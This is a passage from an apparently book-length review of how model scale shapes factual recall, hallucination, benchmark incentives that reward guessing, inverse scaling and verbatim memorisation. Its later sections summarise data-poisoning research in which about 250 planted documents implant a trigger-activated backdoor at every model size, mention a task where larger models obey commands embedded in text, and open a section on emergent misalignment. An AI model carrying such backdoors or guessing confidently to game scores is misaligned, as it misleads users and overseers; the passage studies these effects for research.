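Two other studies seem to contradict these results, and each other. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) concludes that models' knowledge hardly improves beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters. Marín tested OPT and Pythia, two older families of open models, in January 2024. The OPT models' accuracy on the knowledge test stayed at about 20% from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, while their accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%.

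The knowledge test consisted of 250 multiple-choice questions from the mathematics sections of MMLU, including abstract algebra. A model that gets these wrong may know all the relevant definitions but be unable to solve the problem. Every model scored about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The test was too hard for all of them, so it could not have detected differences in what they knew. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU, which suggests that the flat 20% scores aren't reliable either.

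Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, conclude the opposite, that size helps knowledge more than reasoning. They tested 15 models on all MMLU subjects. They measured knowledge by a model's accuracy when it answered immediately, and reasoning by any accuracy it gained from working step by step. Between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models, immediate accuracy rose from 35% to 81%, while the gain from working step by step rose only from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

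This definition favours knowledge because it counts as knowledge any reasoning that a large model does without writing it down, and because a model that already gets 81% right can gain at most 19 points by reasoning. Reasoning did improve with size. When working step by step, the smallest LLaMA model changed 53% of its correct first answers to wrong ones, and the largest only 7%. Training also made a difference. QwQ 32B, which its developers trained to reason, gained 7.9 points from working step by step, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

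Neither study is good evidence about obscure facts, since MMLU mixes recall with problem-solving and covers material that textbooks repeat many times. When researchers test recall directly, larger models make fewer errors, and models get the most common facts right first. On Bojie Li's line, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters raises accuracy by as much as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, so the second gain takes about a hundred times as many additional parameters. The best models correctly answer only 22% to 28% of the questions in the most obscure tier, and some of those answers are probably lucky guesses.

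### Looking facts up

A model that can search the web or a database doesn't need to store every fact. Smith and colleagues recommend search for very rare topics, where a modest amount of extra training text would not be enough. To look up a founding year, the model runs a search and reads a few more tokens, regardless of how often the year appeared in the training text. Facts missing from the training text, including those that emerged after training, are no harder to look up than facts that were in it.

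Looking facts up also requires a different kind of knowledge from remembering them. Searching and reading apply to any fact, so they are much closer to rules than to stored items. When Merullo and colleagues removed memorised text from a model, its accuracy fell much less on questions that came with a source text than on questions it had to answer from memory. Small models have been improving quickly at skills like these. A small model with a good search tool should therefore be able to beat a much larger one without it on obscure facts, except when it fails to search.

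A model that can search still needs some stored knowledge. It has to detect that it lacks a fact, which is a separate problem from storing the fact, and it needs enough background on the subject to search for the right thing. In a conversation about a bridge, it can look up the opening year, but it won't look up a relevant engineering report if it hasn't learned that such reports exist.

The source can also be wrong. While preparing the questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li checked obscure entries in Wikidata, a public database, against other web pages. About 95% of founding years passed, but only 25% of headquarters did, often because the organisation had moved. The sample was small, with about 120 checks in all. A larger model that relied on the database would repeat these errors just as a small one would.

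## Guessing when the fact is missing

A model that hasn't stored the year a museum opened can say so, or it can name a year anyway, which researchers call hallucination. Larger models lack fewer such facts, as the previous section showed, but whether a model guesses when it lacks one depends on its policy. The policy "say that you don't know when your answer is probably wrong" works for museums, birthdays and court cases alike, including ones that never came up in training, so it is much closer to a rule than to a stored fact. If models can learn it as a rule, even a small model should be able to avoid making things up. A large model that hasn't learned it should keep guessing about the facts it still lacks.

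### Why a good predictor makes things up

Pretraining teaches a model to guess when it doesn't know a fact. In obituaries and biographies, the words "was born on" are followed by a date and practically never by "I have no idea". A model trained to predict such text should therefore give nearly all its probability to dates. If it knows nothing about the person, its best prediction spreads that probability evenly over 365 days. This is a sound prediction, but when the model writes text, it has to pick one date, and on average it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

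In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower limit on how often calibrated models hallucinate arbitrary facts, their term for idiosyncratic ones. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

The limit depends on how many facts the training text lacks. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. Removing a random statement from the text removes its fact entirely only if that fact appears exactly once. The chance of this is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, and the next statement from the same source should contain a new fact about equally often.

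Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further birthday statements should then concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

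error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of sole mentions (0.2), m is the number of wrong answers to each question (364), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is (explained below). If δ is zero, the lower limit is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model will give a false birthday in answer to at least 18% of questions, provided that people come up as often in the questions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model errs on no more than about 20%, so the limit could not be much higher. With only 100,000 statements, the third term alone would be 0.33, which would make the limit negative and therefore uninformative.

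The argument uses the birthdays that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many never appear. It doesn't assume that the model forgets the ones that appear once. A model large enough to memorize all 20 million would face the same limit, so adding parameters can't lower it.

### Why rules are different

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result, which covers rules as well as facts. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training text and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test if we count a response as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/m. When the model writes text,

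error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − v/m − δ

where v is the number of valid responses to a question. For an unknown birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including all the correct ones, and since these make up half of the test, its error rate there is 1/2. In this case δ is zero and v is 1, so the formula gives a limit of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

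A model that has learned spelling patterns can easily tell valid words from misspellings, so the first term is close to zero and the formula doesn't imply any mistakes. This is a statistical version of the claim that errors on rule-governed knowledge can disappear while errors on item-specific knowledge remain.

Models also make errors that these limits don't make unavoidable. Most publications appear several times in the training text, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists, but invented references have still been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give better references. Models also miscount letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten attempts. The model receives the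 word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### How a model escapes the limit

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. In the formulas, δ measures how far the model is from meeting a weaker version of this requirement. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and how often those responses occur in the text. Training on next-token prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

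The limit therefore applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a list of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it escapes the limit because its δ is large, since it says "I don't know" far more often than that phrase appears in the training text. Poor calibration in this sense is not a defect in an assistant, and post-training often makes models less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards.

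The formulas also don't reliably predict the exact hallucination rate of a particular model. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that how strongly sole mentions and calibration affect hallucination varies a lot with the model and the data, so they rely only on the direction of the relationship. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's limit no longer constrains the rate when the training text is large enough, unless one also assumes something about how probable the unseen facts are.

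### Tests that reward guessing

Models still guess, even though post-training can teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess because of the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and none if it admits that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better by abstaining. More generally, if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above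 t.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so a change that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse.

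Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed this with four models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They had each model answer every question twice, compare its answers, and abstain if the two differed. With GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would probably prefer the version that abstains, but it has lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy, but all four models scored higher when a point was subtracted for each wrong answer.

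The researchers then stated the marking scheme in the question. Without retraining or comparing answers, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty for a wrong answer was one point. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, which suggests that they had already learned something like a general rule for when to abstain. But they applied it too rarely. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

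The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful change, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores. Measuring that would require training similar models under different marking schemes. Post-training can also reward other habits that make answers less accurate, such as agreeing with the user.

A 2024 result fits the idea that training encouraged guessing. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger, more extensively trained models avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more plausible-sounding wrong answers. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones differ widely in how readily they decline to answer.

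### Accuracy and hallucination in current models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models have to answer without searching and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong.

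The benchmark has three measures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 80% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of those questions, not that 80% of all its answers were wrong. The last column below gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

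| Version and date | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Version 1, November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Version 1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Version 1, November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Version 1, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 24% |
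| Version 1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

The rates for the two Fable models are calculated from rounded scores, so the 57% could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Scores from versions 1 and 1.1 of the benchmark are also not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

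Accuracy has risen quickly. GPT-5.5 reached 57% on the original version in about April 2026, and Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy on version 1.1. But Fable 5.2 still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to tiny models. In Artificial Analysis' ranking from autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have lower rates, at 4% each.

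A model's size therefore doesn't determine whether it guesses. Jackson and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the open models in their first round of tests, where larger models had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy but differed by 17 points in hallucination rate, so a difference in knowledge can't explain that gap.

However, a low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can identify which questions it can answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025. A small model may get a low rate by declining nearly every question, including some it could have answered. Learning to abstain usefully is harder because the model has to separate the facts it has from those it lacks.

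The last column of the table also shows that knowledge alone can prevent many false statements. When Fable 5.2 lacks the answer, it guesses much more readily than Claude 4.5 Haiku did. But it lacks far fewer answers, so it gives fewer wrong ones overall, even though it took the harder version of the test. Haiku would still be safer to rely on for questions beyond a model's knowledge.

Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which may measure something else. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and a few hours later gave 2%.

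### Longer answers and web search

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make things up in longer conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite sources, and an automated judge looked up the sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or didn't support it. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions, and one was enough to fail the whole response.

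Web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. On research questions, search mostly stopped the models from citing the wrong papers, with such failures falling from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. But 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still went beyond what the source supported, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

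*HalluHard* requires detailed answers and measures the share of claims that are false. Larger models did better, with rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 79.5%, worse than the two larger Claude models, even though it had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. These results are compatible because a model that knows less has more opportunities to go wrong in a detailed answer, while AA-Omniscience measures only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer.

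Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with short questions to find out when models abstain. Some questions were about artworks and research papers that didn't exist. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in a model, whereas an obscure one may leave enough of one to prompt a guess. If so, a model that has learned when to abstain will still make most of its false statements about things that appeared a few times in its training data, because it has learned their names but not the details.

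## Memorised items that override the task

A memorised item can displace what a rule or an instruction calls for. This is the opposite of a child saying "goed", where a rule displaces a stored form. For example, a model asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" may still write "fonder". It makes this mistake because it has learned the saying, so teaching it more sayings won't help. The three claims about scale don't cover this case, because they concern things a model has failed to learn. If larger models store more phrases and reproduce them more confidently, this error could become more common as models grow.

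### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling is when performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a 2022 contest that offered prizes for examples, which the organisers had trouble finding themselves. Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 questions on which larger versions of GPT-3 did worse. The organisers then tested the questions on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the entrants could not use. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, because a set with a wrong answer key would show inverse scaling too. People agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

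Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize of $5,000 and none won anything higher. According to Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, this was because no entry strongly demonstrated that the failure would matter in real use. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Datasets | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text outweighs the instruction | 4 | Giving a famous phrase its usual ending |
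| The model imitates mistakes in its training text | 1 | Rejecting a valid argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Answering a question as if it didn't contain "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt mislead the model | 2 | Judging a bet by its outcome instead of its odds |

The "heavy" example comes from Memo Trap, one of the four datasets in the first row. It has 936 prompts with two possible endings each, so guessing gives 50%. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size, from above 50% to below it. GPT-4 also scored below 50%, lower than every GPT-3 model. The people who checked the sample agreed with every answer. The test's one flaw is that "fonder" could begin a longer ending that still finishes with "heavy".

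Two other datasets in this group show the same conflict. In one, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and larger models more often answered 3. In the other, the model must repeat a sentence containing a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models more often corrected it. Accuracy on this second task fell more steeply with size in two model families that developers had trained further to follow instructions or satisfy users.

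The fourth dataset fits the explanation less well. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them, and the last sentence contains a command. The smallest models could not do the task, mid-sized ones could, and the largest did worse than the mid-sized ones because they began to obey the command. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this decline may come from a growing ability to follow instructions, which has little to do with memorised text.

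A study of the word "few" helps explain how a model can get worse at a task without losing any ability. Communications of the ACM reports that James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on over 900 sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". Larger models were worse at predicting plausible last words after "few". Michaelov thinks this happened because they had learned more thoroughly that squirrels go with nuts, and this association increasingly outweighed the effect of a single word, rather than because they had become less sensitive to "few".

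Entrants in the contest were looking for inverse scaling, so their results can't show how common it is. But most of the winning datasets produced it in several model families, so the effect is not limited to one company's models.

### Swapped function names

Programming gives a cleaner test, because a computer language has exact rules. In Python, *len* gives the length of something and *print* displays it. One line of code can swap the two names, so that *print* gives the length of something and *len* displays it. This works for any names, so someone who understands the rule can apply it to a pair they have never seen swapped.

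Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from public code and added a line before each function that swapped two of the built-in names the function used. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to two continuations. One followed the swap, and the other used the names in the ordinary way, which was now wrong. Every model preferred the wrong continuation every time.

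Because accuracy was zero, the models could differ only in how strongly they preferred the wrong version. This preference generally grew with size in the OPT and GPT-3 families, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, but stayed about the same in CodeGen, a family trained on code. These trends are rough because each family had only a few sizes.

Comparing probabilities may be a harsh test, since the ordinary version resembles millions of lines in the training data. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore also showed chat models both programs and asked which was correct. The two Claude models of the time chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, with the larger one doing better, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Random choice would have given 50%, so the models consistently favoured the usual way of writing the code, even though it was wrong here.

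### Curves that turned back up

Some of the downward trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning datasets. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six datasets, kept getting worse on four, and improved throughout on one.

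The table shows accuracy on the three datasets in which memorised text conflicts with the instruction and answers are scored as right or wrong. In the rows marked "with reasoning", the prompt included one solved example that explained its steps.

| Task | Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous phrases | Original | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
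| Famous phrases | With reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Repeating mistakes | Original | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Repeating mistakes | With reasoning | 0.8% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Redefined symbols | Original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefined symbols | With reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains an easier task that distracts from the real one. The smallest models can do neither and score near chance. Mid-sized models can do the easier task, such as completing the famous phrase, so they consistently give the wrong answer. The largest models can also do the real task and ignore the distraction. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It also fits the second task poorly, because the smallest model was right 92.6% of the time.

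The recovery was only partial. With the original prompts, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on all three tasks. The solved example helped much more than size did, raising the 62-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 90.4% on famous phrases. That model could therefore follow the instruction but usually didn't without the example. The smallest model's very low scores with reasoning have a different cause, probably that it could not work in steps at all.

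### Familiar puzzles in current models

The contest datasets have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Newly altered puzzles avoid this problem. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation.

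Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted the original and altered versions of the riddles ten times each, without extended reasoning. On average, they solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

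The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is the most direct evidence that the memorised riddle causes the error, because a general weakness at riddles would lower both scores.

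In an altered riddle, asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary visit suggests a trick, and a model that has almost always seen such questions with tricks has some reason to expect one. Fascendini and colleagues accept this but point out that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. People given the same questions mostly answered them literally.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least between the two versions, and it answered the large majority of the altered riddles literally. Accuracy fell most for Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, so the study can't show whether size helps. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop for 11 models tested on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than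 people on the altered ones, often repeating the memorised solution.

Reasoning before answering could give a model time to notice the change. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran the contest tasks on reasoning models and found little sign that longer reasoning made performance worse. But a familiar framing can still mislead a reasoning model. In another test, they asked how many items someone has when they have, for example, an apple and an orange, but phrased the question like a famous paradox and added irrelevant mathematical puzzles. OpenAI's o3 did better when there were more puzzles. Gema and colleagues think the puzzles made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 stopped treating the question as difficult.

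### Ciphers and probable answers

A memorised phrase is an extreme case of probable text. Models may also favour an answer they have never seen if it reads like something people would write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode a message, one moves each letter back by the same number of places, whether or not the result is a sensible sentence.

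With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Another test used probable sentences with a single word changed. In a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On these sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable version more often than the correct one.

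Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is choosing between two possible decodings, A and B, of the same code. The odds between them are

P(A | code) / P(B | code) = [P(code | A) / P(code | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right is how much better A fits the coded letters than B, and the second is how much more probable A is than B as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the wrong answer has no chance of fitting the letters, so the second ratio doesn't matter. A real model is less certain. Suppose A is "chanted", the correct word, and B is "changed". If "chanted" fits the letters 20 times as well but "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence, the model favours the wrong word by 5 to 1. If the model decodes more reliably, so that "chanted" fits 1,000 times as well, it favours the correct word by 10 to 1.

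The same reasoning suggests why increasing a model's size can either hurt or help when the correct answer is improbable. A larger model predicts ordinary text better, which can make it favour the usual answer more strongly, but it can also follow the letters, or an instruction, more reliably. Performance should fall with size while the first effect grows faster, then rise once the second grows faster, which would produce a U-shaped curve.

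GPT-4 also knew the ciphers themselves more as separate items than as a general rule. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones in web text, and below 3% on each of the other 22. Its wrong answers were often well-known quotations. It decoded one message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have learned a more general procedure, although it too was noticeably better at 13.

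GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task McCoy and colleagues tried, but both models' accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was and how common the task was. This comparison gives some idea of the effect of scale, though the two models differ in more than size.

The same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they report that o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller.

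Rare versions of a task caused o1 much less trouble than they caused GPT-4. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly (99.9%), although people nearly always use first letters. Differences reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting a list of words that all began with "i", where o1 was better at alphabetical order than reverse order. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. When forming acronyms and decoding ciphers, it used far more tokens on the rare versions than on the common ones, although its accuracy was nearly the same. So o1 had learned the procedures much more generally than GPT-4 had, but the probability of the answer still affected how well it carried them out.

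### Planted associations

The memorised items discussed so far came from ordinary text, where famous phrases appear thousands of times. An attacker can also add items to the training data deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the added text trains a model to behave in a particular way when a certain trigger appears and normally otherwise. Researchers had usually measured such attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share means more documents, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack.

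Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless output. The attack counted as successful if the model wrote nonsense after the trigger and coherent text without it.

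The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models'. If success had depended on this share, the attack would have needed over 5,000 documents in the largest models. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all sizes, after the models had been trained on about the same number of planted documents.

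A likely reason is that a distinctive trigger has almost no neighbours. "Wrung" competes with thousands of verbs that take -ed, and more English text adds examples that push the model towards "wringed". In Plaut and colleagues' formula, the strength of this competition depends on how much the other items overlap with the exception. Their exception with a frequency of 20 gets a response of 0.89, but if its neighbours become 20 times as common, the response falls to almost −1. An item that overlaps with nothing keeps a response of 0.96 however common everything else becomes. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no examples of normal text following it and little reason to unlearn the association.

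Another possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text, but this can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the same number of planted documents worked about equally well. In a separate post-training experiment, they kept the model the same and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, which again made little difference.

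These results suggest that, for an isolated item such as a backdoor, the number of times it appears matters much more than its share of the text. They seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' account, in which a task's share of the data determines whether a network of a given size learns it. But their tasks required a model to work out the hidden order of 100 words from many different examples, whereas a backdoor is one association repeated in every planted document.

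In another experiment, the researchers taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been arranged. Other training can therefore interfere even with an item that has no close neighbours.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the constant number of examples may not hold for models many times that size. The planted behaviours were also simple. A behaviour with several steps, such as a harmful action by an AI agent in a particular situation, might need more examples, and the number might then grow with the size of the model. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. One study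 suggested that a backdoor of the same kind does survive. Another found that backdoors persist more often in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

### Verbatim memorisation

A model can mistake an altered quotation or riddle for the original only if it has memorised something close to the original. Researchers measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Memorisation also matters for privacy and copyright, since the passage may be someone's email or part of a book.

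Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how memorisation grows with model size. They trained existing models further on a million short passages from each of six collections, in a single pass. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly. They left out passages that the model could recite before this training.

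In the Qwen-2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorised passages grew in proportion to N^0.39 to N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large memorised about 2.5 to 6.8 times as many passages. Storage capacity grows faster than this, since Morris and colleagues found in 2025 that it is roughly proportional to model size. A model can have room for a passage and still not memorise it after seeing it once.

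The type of text mattered even more than size. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised 0.015% of passages from general web pages and 4.6% of those from a collection of company emails, a rate about 300 times as high. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorisation in emails and chatbot conversations to duplicates and templates. Email signatures and legal notices, for example, recur with few or no changes. In the conversations, a passage's compressibility and number of copies were enough to predict quite accurately whether a model would memorise it.

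The researchers could also predict memorisation from how the model responded to a passage before any further training. Some of the passages it later memorised were already easy for it to predict. Others were hard at first but became much easier after a single training step, and a third group improved slowly and was the hardest to identify in advance. For the web pages, the 1% of passages ranked most at risk contained 92% to 99% of those the models later memorised. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked passages and trained a model again, it memorised far less and was almost as useful.

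Verbatim memorisation depends partly on knowledge of regular patterns. A model that already knows how a legal notice usually continues has to store only the few words that differ, much as a network that can produce "helped" needs to learn little more to produce "kept". With a random string of the same length, the model has to store the whole string. Larger models know more of these patterns, which may be one reason they can memorise a passage after seeing it fewer times.

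## Narrow training that produces broad misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. If these examples show bad conduct in one area, such as programming, the model may start to behave badly in other areas too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles overregularisation in children, who add -ed to irregular verbs. The model tends to learn the simple pattern "behave badly" and apply it everywhere, rather than learn a pattern with an exception, such as "behave well, except when writing code".

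### The insecure-code experiment

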